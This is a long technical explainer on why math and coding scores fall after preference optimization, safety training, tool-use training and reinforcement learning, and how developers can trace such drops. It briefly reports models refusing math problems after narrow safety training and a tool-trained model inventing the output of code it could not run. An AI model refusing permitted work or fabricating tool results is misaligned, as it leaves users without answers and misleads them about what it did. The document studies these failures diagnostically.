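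Methods with higher win rates tended to do worse at math. Across the nine methods, the correlation between win rate and GSM8K score is −0.91 on Llama 3 Instruct, −0.66 on Mistral Instruct, −0.57 on Llama 3 Base and −0.19 on Mistral Base. With so few methods, only the Llama 3 Instruct correlation is clearly not due to chance.

Meng and colleagues ran six standard tests, including the math test GSM8K. On Llama 3 Base, SimPO raised the average score from 62.3 to 63.4 even though GSM8K fell by 15 points. The average alone would have hidden this loss because TruthfulQA rose by 14 points.

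### Why preference optimization might hurt math

Meng and colleagues suggest that the training may widen the gap between two responses without making the better one more likely. DPO rewards only the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, measured relative to the reference model. If those log-probabilities start at −20 and −22 and end at −25 and −35, the gap grows from 2 to 10, which DPO rewards, but the preferred response becomes about 150 times less likely ($e^5\approx148$). Math is especially vulnerable because a right and a wrong solution can differ by one token, as in "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 + 2 = 5". Lowering the probability of the wrong solution can then also lower the probability of nearly all the text in the right one.

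Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, worked out when this happens. Let $z_w$ and $z_l$ be the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. Let $s_w$ and $s_l$ be their gradients, the directions in which a small change to the weights raises each one fastest. During training,

$$\frac{dz_w}{dt}=d_w\lVert s_w\rVert^2-d_l\langle s_w,s_l\rangle.$$

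Here $d_w$ is how strongly the method pushes the preferred response up, and $d_l$ is how strongly it pushes the rejected one down. The second term offsets the upward push, and it grows with the overlap between the two gradients. In DPO, $d_w$ and $d_l$ are always equal, so the preferred response loses probability whenever $\langle s_w,s_l\rangle$ is larger than $\lVert s_w\rVert^2$. For example, if $s_w$ has length 1, $s_l$ has length 1.5 and their cosine similarity is 0.8, then $\lVert s_w\rVert^2$ is 1 and $\langle s_w,s_l\rangle$ is 1.2, so the preferred response loses probability.

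The *SimPO* results give this explanation some support. Four of the nine methods (RRHF, SLiC-HF, CPO and ORPO) include a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred response. On Llama 3 Instruct, those four lost between 1.3 and 4.1 points on GSM8K, while the other five lost between 10.5 and 24.8. On Llama 3 Base, the four ranged from a loss of 2.0 points to a gain of 3.7, while the other five all lost at least 7. But the four also gained less on AlpacaEval in both setups, so they may have lost less because they changed the model less. The term also doesn't always prevent losses, since RRHF includes it and still fell to 4.8 on Mistral Base.

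A more direct test is to stop the preferred response from losing probability and see whether math scores recover. Chen, Wu and colleagues tried this by rebalancing how strongly training raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. With DPO, this adjustment raised GSM8K scores from 37.6 to 38.2 on Mistral 7B and from 34.7 to 35.7 on Qwen2.5 7B. Both gains are smaller than the standard error of each score, about 1.3 points, so they are weak evidence of an improvement. The comparison also lacks scores from before preference optimization, so it does not show whether DPO had lowered math scores in the first place.

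### The chat template and other explanations

The best alternative explanation is answer format. Meng and colleagues list mismatched chat templates among the possible causes, along with the training data and hyperparameters. A chat template is the set of markers that separates the user's turns from the model's, and a model that learned to answer with one may do badly without it. GSM8K was also the only one of the six tests on which the models had to write out an answer. The other five were multiple choice, so a formatting problem could lower GSM8K scores without affecting the others.

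RRHF on Mistral Base looks like a case of this, because its GSM8K score fell by more than 23 points while its score on every other test fell by at most about six. The DPO and SimPO losses are harder to explain. A mismatched template would have affected the starting models too, so it explains these losses only if preference optimization made the models more dependent on the template.

Meng and colleagues credit ORPO's built-in SFT term with preserving math performance. ORPO did preserve it in the Base setups, but lost about four points in each of the Instruct setups. KTO gained ten points on Mistral Base but lost almost 12 on Llama 3 Instruct. The same method can evidently help or hurt math, depending on the starting model and the data.

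### Later evidence on the same trade-off

Najafi and Fyshe (2025), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, measured how general ability changed during preference optimization. They trained models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters for five epochs (passes over the data), at three values of the drift setting $\beta$. At each point they recorded the win rate against the starting model, judged by GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests. The tests include math word problems but not GSM8K or code.

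Their results show that picking a checkpoint by win rate can reduce accuracy. For the 8B Llama 3 model under DPO, the most accurate checkpoint scored 59.2% on the ten tests and won 64.0% of comparisons. The checkpoint with the highest win rate won 64.5%, half a point more, but scored 57.4%, 1.8 points less. At 1B, the checkpoint with the highest win rate gained 4.9 points in win rate over the most accurate one but lost 3.9 points in accuracy. These figures overstate the trade-off somewhat, because each compares the best of 15 checkpoints on one measure with the best on the other, and the best results are partly due to chance.

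Najafi and Fyshe also introduce their own method, MMPO, which they describe as better at preserving general ability. Their results for the smallest model fit that description well, but at 8B, DPO's best checkpoints had both higher win rates and higher accuracy than MMPO's. Najafi and Fyshe could not reproduce SimPO's advantage over DPO, but at 8B they trained only a small set of added weights, whereas Meng and colleagues trained the whole model.

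Preference optimization does not always cost math. In the CapTrack study, DPO recovered some of the math that earlier supervised fine-tuning had lost.

### General training after reasoning training

Developers of reasoning models often train hard on math and code first, and then want the result to chat, follow instructions and use tools as well. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team published scores for its 32-billion-parameter model after the last three of its four post-training stages:

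- Stage 2 was reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers.
- Stage 3, which the team calls thinking mode fusion, was supervised fine-tuning on a mix of long reasoning and short direct answers, so that users can switch reasoning off.
- Stage 4 was reinforcement learning on more than 20 general tasks, such as following formats and calling tools.

The scores below are with reasoning switched on.

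| Test | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (chat win rate) | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| ToolUse (in-house test) | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 |
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (short programs) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |

The team had tried to prevent such a loss from fine-tuning by having the stage 2 model write the reasoning examples for stage 3. It conjectures that training on a broader range of general tasks weakened the model's specialized ability on hard problems. It accepted the loss to make the model more versatile, which seems reasonable for a general assistant that gained 22 points on tool use and 12 on following instructions.

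The loss is less certain than the table suggests. The team sampled 64 answers to each of the 30 AIME problems and averaged the scores, so the sampling error on the difference between stages 2 and 4 is at most about 1.2 points. The 2.4-point drop is therefore probably real on those 30 problems, though it amounts to less than one problem's worth of correct answers. A comparison on so few problems can't reliably detect a general drop smaller than about seven points, even if the same problems are hard for both checkpoints.

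For LiveCodeBench, the report gives the dates of the problems (October 2024 to February 2025) but not the number of samples. If there were 200 problems, the 2.7-point drop would equal about five problems. Math and code scores both fell in both stages, which is more convincing than a single fall. But if each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all four would still fall one time in 16.

Checkpoint selection could explain part of the drop. During stage 2, the team tracked its largest model's AIME 2024 score, which rose from 70.1 to 85.1 over 170 steps. If the team also used that test to decide when to stop training the 32B model, the 32B model's stage 2 score would be slightly inflated by chance, and later scores would tend to look worse by comparison. With reasoning switched off, the 32B model's AIME score rose from 28.5 to 31.0 in stage 4, so the general training did not hurt math in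 that mode.

Cao, Zhang and Bloem (2026), in *Fusion Training for Mathematical Generalization in Large Language Models*, ran a controlled test of mixing long and short answers. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 1,500 long solutions to hard problems, plus 375 to 6,000 short solutions to GSM8K problems. They tried three orders (long first, short first and interleaved) and trained each combination three times. With reasoning switched on, accuracy averaged over the three orders was 22.4% with the fewest short solutions and 19.9% with the most.

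This matches the direction the Qwen team's conjecture predicts, but the effect is small and uneven. The lowest average, 18.9%, came from a middle ratio, and the gap between the highest and lowest averages is about 13 of the 375 test problems. When the two kinds of data were equal in number, all three orders still beat the untuned model with reasoning switched on, so the mixture reduced a gain but did not cause a loss.

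The accuracies are also oddly low, given that Cao and colleagues chose problems that a 72B model solved more than 96% of the time, and that Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model from the same family, scores 93.4% on MATH-500 with reasoning on. A limit on response length may have lowered the 4B model's accuracy, in which case the experiment partly measures how the training changed the length of its reasoning. Every example was about math, so the study can't test whether general tasks such as role-play or tool use cause the harm.

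### Safety training of reasoning models

The largest losses in this literature come from teaching reasoning models to refuse. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took three open reasoning models that other groups had built on the same 32B Qwen model and fine-tuned each for five epochs on 1,000 harmful requests with safe responses. They used two datasets, DirectRefusal, which they made, and SafeChain, which came from earlier work by Jiang and colleagues. Every response in DirectRefusal has the same short piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. The responses in SafeChain have long reasoning written by a DeepSeek R1 model.

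Harm is the share of 1,000 new harmful requests to which the model gave an answer that an automated moderation model classified as harmful. All figures are percentages.

| Model and measure | Before | DirectRefusal | SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B, AIME 2024 | 40.0 | 13.3 | 30.0 |
| s1.1-32B, GPQA | 58.6 | 35.4 | 51.5 |
| s1.1-32B, MATH-500 | 91.6 | 48.8 | 87.4 |
| s1.1-32B, harmful answers | 60.4 | 0.8 | 30.8 |
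| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, GPQA | 55.6 | 40.4 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, harmful answers | 50.7 | 6.3 | 42.1 |
| LIMO-32B, GPQA | 49.5 | 34.8 | 41.4 |
| LIMO-32B, harmful answers | 29.5 | 1.2 | 30.5 |

Safety training on DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers from s1.1-32B, but it cut the model's average on three reasoning tests from 63.4 to 32.5. That is lower than the 40.8 the Qwen model averaged before reasoning training turned it into s1.1. The reasoning training had also raised the share of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%.

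SafeChain reduced both reasoning accuracy and harmful answers less than DirectRefusal did. On s1.1, average reasoning accuracy fell by about 2.4 points for every ten-point cut in harmful answers with SafeChain, compared with 5.2 points with DirectRefusal. On LIMO, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by eight points without improving safety.

DirectRefusal's losses are much too big to be noise, but SafeChain's are less clear. Every score matches a whole number of questions, which suggests that each model answered each question once. If so, after SafeChain training s1.1 answered three fewer questions correctly on AIME, 14 fewer on GPQA and 21 fewer on MATH-500. Only the MATH-500 loss would be statistically significant in an unpaired test. DeepSeek's GPQA score fell by two questions. Huang and colleagues note that SafeChain's creators had reported gains on some reasoning tests, but these results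 are too noisy to settle the disagreement.

The best alternative explanation for the DirectRefusal losses is that the models stopped reasoning at length. After five passes over 1,000 examples with the same brief reasoning, a model may reason just as briefly about a math problem, or refuse it. Huang and colleagues do not report response lengths or refusals on the math tests, which would show whether this happened. They also had no control group trained on short answers to harmless questions, so the experiment can't separate losses caused by learning to refuse from losses caused by learning to be brief.

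They conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. The experiment used only one training method and had no ordinary questions in the safety data, so it doesn't support such a strong conclusion. They also conjecture, more usefully, that safety training harms reasoning less when the data resemble the model's own writing. This would explain why SafeChain, which a DeepSeek model wrote, barely affected the DeepSeek model's reasoning. It also agrees with the earlier finding that models forget less when they train on their own outputs. But SafeChain barely made the DeepSeek model safer either, so the model may just have learned little from it.

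Later work has mostly tried to reduce the safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which shorter safety reasoning gave a better trade-off. But DirectRefusal had very short reasoning and a very high tax, so length alone can't determine the trade-off. Using identical reasoning in every example may be the bigger problem.

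*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that existing remedies reduce the tax safety training places on reasoning but leave a slight loss. The survey defines the tax as something that safety training "inevitably" causes, which rules out safety training without a tax by definition. *SAVeR²* (2026) counts a tax only if the reasoning score drops after safety training, so a method can have none. *SAVeR²* tries to avoid the tax with a short stage of supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on moderately difficult examples.

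The best evidence that alignment training need not reduce math and coding ability is the 2026 reinforcement learning experiment in which replacing 5% of the training mix with alignment-focused data improved both. That experiment kept the other tasks in the mix, whereas in the DirectRefusal experiment Huang and colleagues trained only on harmful requests, after the reasoning training had finished.

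### Tool use

Training a model to use a tool can make it worse at working without one. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wanted Qwen3 reasoning models to run Python while solving math problems. They fine-tuned the 4B model on solutions by GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model that often runs short pieces of Python. They tested the fine-tuned model with and without Python on benchmarks including HMMT, a university-run contest for high school students, and BeyondAIME, a set of problems harder than AIME's.

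| Fine-tuning data | HMMT 2025, with Python | BeyondAIME, with Python | BeyondAIME, text only | Text-only responses cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 50.3 | 54.3 | 0% |
| Tool use only | 75.0 | 53.5 | 34.1 | 44% |
| Tool use and text-only solutions | 78.3 | 53.0 | 49.0 | 19% |

A developer who tested the model only with Python would have seen a gain of almost 17 points on HMMT and missed a loss of 20 points on text-only problems. Cheng and colleagues read some of the failed responses and found that the model wrote programs as if it had a tool to run them. It made up their output and revised them in response until it ran out of tokens.

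Much of the loss therefore came from unfinished responses. If none of the cut-off responses counted as correct, the model got about 61% of its completed responses right (34.1 out of 56), compared with 54.3% before the training. The problems it finished were probably easier than average, so this does not prove that its math was intact, but it makes it unlikely that the model had forgotten how to do math. Adding text-only solutions to the training data recovered about three quarters of the loss and did not hurt performance with Python.

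Offering these models a tool lowered their scores even without any training. With Python available, the original 4B model fell from 54.3 to 50.3 on BeyondAIME and a 30B model fell from 66.0 to 58.0, although the 4B model averaged only 0.07 tool calls per response and the 30B model made almost none. The drop therefore came entirely from the setup. A developer who tests the old checkpoint without tools and the new one with them could mistake a drop like this for a regression.

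Cheng and colleagues then trained the models further with reinforcement learning on hard problems, and most of the loss disappeared. Without Python, the final 4B model beat the original on four of five math tests, including BeyondAIME (58.5 against 54.3). On the fifth, AIME 2025, it scored 79.2 against 82.5, a difference of one problem in 30, which is too small to be meaningful. The final 30B model matched or beat its original on all five tests.

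### The cases side by side

The table omits Cao and colleagues' study because their training never lowered the 4B model's reasoning below its starting level in the comparison they report. It also omits Najafi and Fyshe's study because its ten-test average does not separate math from other abilities.

| Source | Training | What improved | What fell | Best alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
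| Meng and colleagues | DPO on Llama 3 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2: 26.0 to 40.3 | GSM8K: 68.7 to 49.8 | Answer format |
| Meng and colleagues | SimPO on Llama 3 8B Base | AlpacaEval 2: 6.2 to 22.0 | GSM8K: 46.3 to 31.5 | Answer format |
| *Qwen3 Technical Report* | Mode fusion and general RL on Qwen3-32B | Arena-Hard: 86.8 to 93.8 | AIME 2024: 83.8 to 81.4; LiveCodeBench: 68.4 to 65.7 | Too few problems; lucky stage 2 score |
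| Huang and colleagues | DirectRefusal on s1.1-32B | Harmful answers: 60.4% to 0.8% | MATH-500: 91.6 to 48.8 | Much shorter reasoning, or needless refusals |
| Huang and colleagues | SafeChain on s1.1-32B | Harmful answers: 60.4% to 30.8% | MATH-500: 91.6 to 87.4 | One answer per question |
| Cheng and colleagues | Tool-use SFT on Qwen3-4B | HMMT 2025 with Python: 58.3 to 75.0 | BeyondAIME, text only: 54.3 to 34.1 | Responses that ran out of tokens |

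The alternative explanations matter for choosing a repair, but under most of them the loss still harms users. When a model runs out of tokens or refuses a math problem, the user gets no answer, even if the model could have solved it under other conditions. Answer format is the exception, since people who use a model through a chat product won't notice if it fails GSM8K only because the test omits its chat template.

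### Evidence that math and code often improve

Most of these experiments used narrow data. DirectRefusal contains only refusals, the first tool-use recipe contained only tool use, and UltraFeedback is mainly about helpfulness. Developers who keep math and code in the training mix often report gains. Olmo 3 improved at math in every stage, and Harmon and colleagues found large math gains in most of the models they compared, though some of those gains probably came from better prompts.

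In 2022, OpenAI published InstructGPT's losses in reading and translation. The same year, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that alignment training lowered their smaller models' scores on standard language tests but raised their larger models' scores. However, CapTrack did not find larger models consistently less prone to losses, and Huang and colleagues saw their largest losses at 32 billion parameters.

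## Finding the cause of a drop

A score can fall because the model has lost an ability, because it no longer shows an ability it still has, or because something outside the model has changed. Once a paired test shows that a drop is real, developers should find its cause before retraining. The checks below are in rough order of increasing effort, but the last one should come first if users complain and the weights have not changed.

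| Check | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun both checkpoints with correct templates and equal token limits | The drop disappears | The test setup caused it |
| Read about 50 flipped items | Most are unreadable answers, cut-off responses or refusals | The model may still be able to do the task |
| Add worked examples to the prompt | The gap between checkpoints closes | Failed elicitation |
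| Measure pass@k | The gap closes at large *k* | The model finds the answer less often but can still find it |
| Measure pass@k | The gap remains at large *k* | Correct answers have become very rare or disappeared |
| Test every intermediate checkpoint | The score falls suddenly | The training just before the fall caused it |
| Retrain without parts of the data | The score recovers | The missing data caused it |
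| Compare the live product with the same weights in a test | Only the product is worse | A fault in serving, settings or the system prompt |

### Rerunning both checkpoints

Developers should also rerun the old checkpoint, because the grading software may have changed since its last test. They should print the exact text that each model receives and check that it uses the right chat template. A mismatched template can lower scores, as Meng and colleagues warned about their own GSM8K results. Temperature, reasoning effort and access to tools also have to be the same for both checkpoints.

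Equal token limits can still favor one checkpoint. Suppose a limit of 8,000 tokens cuts off 2% of the old checkpoint's responses and 15% of the new one's. Developers should raise the limit until it cuts off few responses from either. If the drop then disappears, the new checkpoint can still solve the problems but needs more tokens, so its responses take longer and cost users more.

### Reading the flipped items

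Next, developers should read about 50 items that changed from right to wrong. If 20 of the 50 responses were cut off, the 95% interval for the share of cut-off responses among all such items is about 26% to 54%, which is precise enough to identify a main cause. Reading some of the items that changed from wrong to right also helps, because a kind of error that is equally common in both directions does not explain the drop.

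Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The models are old, but the study has good examples of most of the failures that developers need to look for:

- Parsing failure: the answer is right, but the grading program can't read it. When the prompt asked for a yes or no in square brackets, GPT-4 complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, because the June version capitalized the first letter. Developers can fix the program and regrade both checkpoints.
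- Truncation: the response reaches the token limit before the answer. A higher limit helps if the model was making progress, but not if it was repeating itself or inventing the output of a tool.
- Refusal: the model declines to answer. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of a set of opinion survey questions in March and 22.1% in June. Developers may want that on opinion questions, but refusals on math problems suggest that the safety data are too broad.
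- Shortened reasoning: the model skips steps it used to write. GPT-4's average response to a question about prime numbers fell from 821 characters to about four.
- Wrong reasoning: the model works through the problem at its usual length and makes a mistake. This is the best sign of lost ability, though it could still be bad luck in one sample.

Parsing failures can also create false gains. Chen and colleagues ran two versions of GPT-4 inside a software framework and tested them on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. The score rose from 1.2% for the March version to 37.8% for the later one. In one example, the March version had found the right answer, but the framework could not parse it because of its format.

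Some responses fit two categories, so developers need a rule for them. In March, GPT-3.5 tended to write "No" and then conclude, after some reasoning, that the number was prime. A program that checks only the first word marks this wrong, but a person who reads the whole response might mark it right.

### The dispute over GPT-4

The same study shows how easily a test can make a change in behavior look like a loss of ability. The first version, published in July 2023, reported large drops in math and code, which many readers took as proof that GPT-4 had got worse. These are GPT-4's scores from that version and a later revision:

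| Test | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? (500 primes) | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Is this number prime? (primes and composites) | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting happy numbers, told to reason step by step | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Counting happy numbers, not told to reason | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| Code, exactly as the model wrote it | 52% | 10% |
| Code, after removing text that is not code | 52% | 70% |

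*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) pointed out that every number in the original math test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor tested the models on 500 composite numbers and found that GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June, while GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. In one response, the March version of GPT-4 listed all the divisors it needed to check, then declared the number prime without checking any. They concluded that all the versions were equally bad at the task.

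Chen and colleagues then added composite numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. If half the numbers were composite and the scores on primes stayed the same, the March version got about 70% of the composites right and the June version got nearly all of them right. The June version was therefore guessing "composite", as Narayanan and Kapoor said, but the March version did better than guessing. The two teams may disagree about the March version because they used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out any number with a factor below 30, so that a model could not succeed by looking at the last digit.

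The happy-number test is more informative. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. When the prompt did not ask for reasoning, the June version did slightly better than the March version. Asking for step-by-step reasoning added 56.6 points in March but only 3.2 in June, which suggests that the model's reasoning had changed more than its arithmetic.

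Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the June version lost marks on code for adding text around its programs, mainly the triple quotes that chat software uses to display code. They were right that this caused the drop, but wrong that the study never checked whether the code was correct. A program had to pass the tests on LeetCode, a site for coding practice. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version solved 70% of the 50 problems, nine more problems than the March version. That gain falls just short of significance in an unpaired test, but it is good evidence against a large loss of coding ability.

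The formatting change still mattered, because the prompt had asked for code only and a company that ran GPT-4's output directly would have found its software broken in June. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a change in behavior can hurt users as much as a loss of ability.

### Lost ability or failed elicitation

In an October 2023 talk, Narayanan and Kapoor said that bringing out GPT-4's abilities now took slightly different prompts. Developers can test for this by adding the same few worked examples to both checkpoints' prompts and seeing whether the gap between their scores shrinks. Both checkpoints need the examples because the old one may improve too. If the old checkpoint rises from 80% to 84% and the new one from 70% to 83%, the gap shrinks from ten points to one, so most of the loss came from the original prompt failing to bring out the new checkpoint's ability. If the new one reaches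 only 74%, the gap is still ten points, which makes lost ability more likely but doesn't prove it, since a different prompt might still work.

In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024), Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan made an early case that fine-tuning changes which task a model infers from a prompt more than it changes the model's ability to do the task. They rewrote prompts to look less like the fine-tuning data, for example by translating them into another language, and recovered some abilities that had seemed lost.

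### What pass@k adds

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 tries. Measuring pass@k at a large *k* therefore shows whether a model can still reach a correct answer that it rarely gives.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* shows how differently the two measures can behave. The Qwen team compared reinforcement learning on math and code with on-policy distillation, starting both from the same Qwen3-8B checkpoint. In on-policy distillation, the model writes responses and learns to match a stronger model's probabilities for them.

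| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024, average | AIME 2024, pass@64 | AIME 2025, average | AIME 2025, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 55.0 | 90.0 | 42.8 | 83.3 |
| After reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 90.0 | 55.5 | 83.3 |
| After on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 93.3 | 65.5 | 86.7 |

Reinforcement learning raised the model's average AIME 2024 score by 12.6 points, but the model could solve 27 of the 30 problems within 64 tries (pass@64) both before and after training. It had become more reliable on problems it could already solve. Distillation did better on both measures with about a tenth of the computing time. The Qwen team takes distillation's higher pass@64 as a sign of greater reasoning potential, but the gain is only one problem in each year's test.

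The same comparison can help explain a drop. Suppose a model's chance of solving each problem falls from 60% to 20%. Its pass@64 stays at almost 100%, so the model can still solve the problems, but most users now get a wrong answer. A high pass@64 therefore helps find the cause of the drop but doesn't justify releasing the model.

Developers can save compute by resampling only the items whose result changed between checkpoints. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) used this method to study a gain. It took 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen math model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved every one within 64 samples, and its average success rate on a single sample was already 23.5%. To investigate a drop, developers would sample the new checkpoint 64 times on each item that the old checkpoint got right and the new one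 got wrong.

Guessing limits how large *k* can usefully be. On four-option questions, random guessing would give a pass@16 of 99%, which makes pass@k useless. On AIME, which has 1,000 possible answers, it would solve about 6% of the problems at *k* = 64 and 64% at *k* = 1,024. Guessing matters less for code, because a lucky guess will hardly ever pass a good set of tests.

### Whether reinforcement learning narrows what a model can solve

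Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes some problems unsolvable for a model while raising its average score. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that it does. They compared models before and after this training on math, code and visual problems. The trained models scored higher with one try per problem, but the original models overtook them as the number of tries grew. With 128 tries on the Minerva math test, an original 32B model led its trained version by about nine points.

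They also tested whether less varied responses or lucky guesses could explain the gap. Training makes a model's responses less varied, so they raised the trained model's temperature to restore the variety, but it still trailed the original at large *k*. To check for lucky guesses, they read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model could solve. The original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model had one for 23 of its 25.

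Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, offers a mechanism. If a model solves a problem with probability $w$ and training samples a group of $G$ responses, the chance that the group contains no correct response is

$$(1-w)^G.$$

When $w$ is 1% and $G$ is 8, a group has about a 92% chance of containing no correct response. Such a group teaches the model almost nothing about the problem, while training on easier problems keeps changing the same weights. The model may lose the rare correct solution before training rewards it.

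Zhou trained a 7B Qwen model on competition math three times. On the Omni-MATH test set, the average pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, and pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%. That fall is about the size of the variation between runs, and on MATH-500 pass@256 rose from 96.2% to 97.2%. These results are more consistent with the model gaining little new ability than with it losing a lot.

Zhou then kept the model close to its original behavior on any problem that the original had failed to solve in eight tries. This raised pass@256 on Omni-MATH to 73.0%, above the original model's score, and pass@1 to 29.0%. The result supports the proposed mechanism and shows that reinforcement learning doesn't have to reduce the range of problems a model can solve.

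*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues instead that pass@k overstates the ability of original models, because they often reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. It introduces CoT-Pass@K, which counts an answer only if the reasoning is also correct. By this measure, a 32B model trained with reinforcement learning still scored high on math tests, while the original model lost credit for many correct answers with flawed reasoning. But an 8B model judged the reasoning, and small models make many mistakes when judging hard math. The objection also doesn't explain why Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in code.

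Some researchers accept that standard training rarely takes a model beyond its original abilities but think better training can. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a model can't learn from problems it never solves unless something outside the reward, such as a planned order of problems, helps it start. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found that short training mostly improved formatting, while longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

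The evidence that standard reinforcement learning adds few newly solvable problems is stronger than the evidence that it removes many. Most of it comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would change the result. People who take the model's first answer clearly benefit, but a system that samples hundreds of programs and keeps one that passes its tests could solve fewer problems after this training. Developers of such a system should measure pass@k with k set to the number of samples they use.

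### Tracing the drop through training

If the drop remains after these checks, developers should run the failing test on every saved checkpoint. A sudden fall suggests that something changed at that step caused it. For example, most of Qwen3-32B's AIME loss came at the thinking mode fusion stage. A slow decline suggests that training went on too long or moved the weights too far.

Results on individual questions change much more during training than the average score does. In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) saved eight checkpoints while training small Qwen models with reinforcement learning or SFT. They found that between 6.4% and 56.1% of questions, depending on the model and the test, were answered correctly at some checkpoint but incorrectly at the last, which they call temporal forgetting.

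The top of that range probably comes mostly from guessing. It is the figure for GPQA, which has four options per question and where the final model scored 25.3%, about the same as chance. Eight checkpoints that guessed independently would produce 65%. The MATH-500 figures, which run from 6.4% to 29.8%, are better evidence because models have to write out an answer.

A further experiment suggests that some of this forgetting is real. Li and colleagues drew 64 answers per problem, either all from the last checkpoint or spread across all eight. Spreading them raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer by more than 19 points on AIME 2024 and by about four on AIME 2025, so different checkpoints could evidently solve different problems. A developer who finds that an earlier checkpoint solved a lost item should sample both checkpoints several times before concluding that the training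 in between caused the loss.

Once developers know which stage caused the drop, they can repeat that stage several times, leaving out a different data source each time. They should replace the removed data with more of the rest to keep the training length the same, because shorter training could also explain a recovery. Testing ten sources with three seeds each takes 30 training runs, so developers may want to use a smaller model and start with the most likely source. Refusals suggest that the safety data caused the drop, and shortened reasoning suggests that brief chat answers did.

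If the score recovers when developers retrain without one data source, that source caused the drop, at least in this mix. If removing each source in turn doesn't help, two sources may do the same damage, or the cause may be a training setting. Developers can then remove sources in pairs or repeat the training stage with gentler settings, such as a lower learning rate.

### Checking the live product

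Users see a model through a product, which adds a system prompt, default settings and software that manages the conversation. Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about Claude Code, its coding agent, to three changes in that layer. As Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explained in April 2026, the model weights were not at fault:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Users complained, but most kept the default, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.
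- On March 26, it began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made the deletion repeat on every later turn, so Claude kept working but forgot why it had made earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
- On April 16, it added a length limit to the system prompt, with at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final responses. Several weeks of tests had shown no regression. Anthropic then removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of tests, and one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It withdrew the limit on April 20.

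Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Tests that called the models directly through Anthropic's API could not have found any of them, because the API was unaffected. The caching bug was especially hard to find because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle and two unrelated internal experiments masked it. Anthropic did not name the test that showed the 3% drop or say how large the test was, so outsiders can't tell how precise that figure is.

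Logs from real sessions can reveal problems that a test suite misses. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analyzed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching before it edited code to editing first. The audit could not determine the causes, but the symptoms it found closely match the changes Anthropic identified.

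The fault can also be in the machines that run the model. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described three bugs of this kind. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English responses, or obvious syntax errors into code. The third, a compiler bug, sometimes made the system discard the most probable next token.

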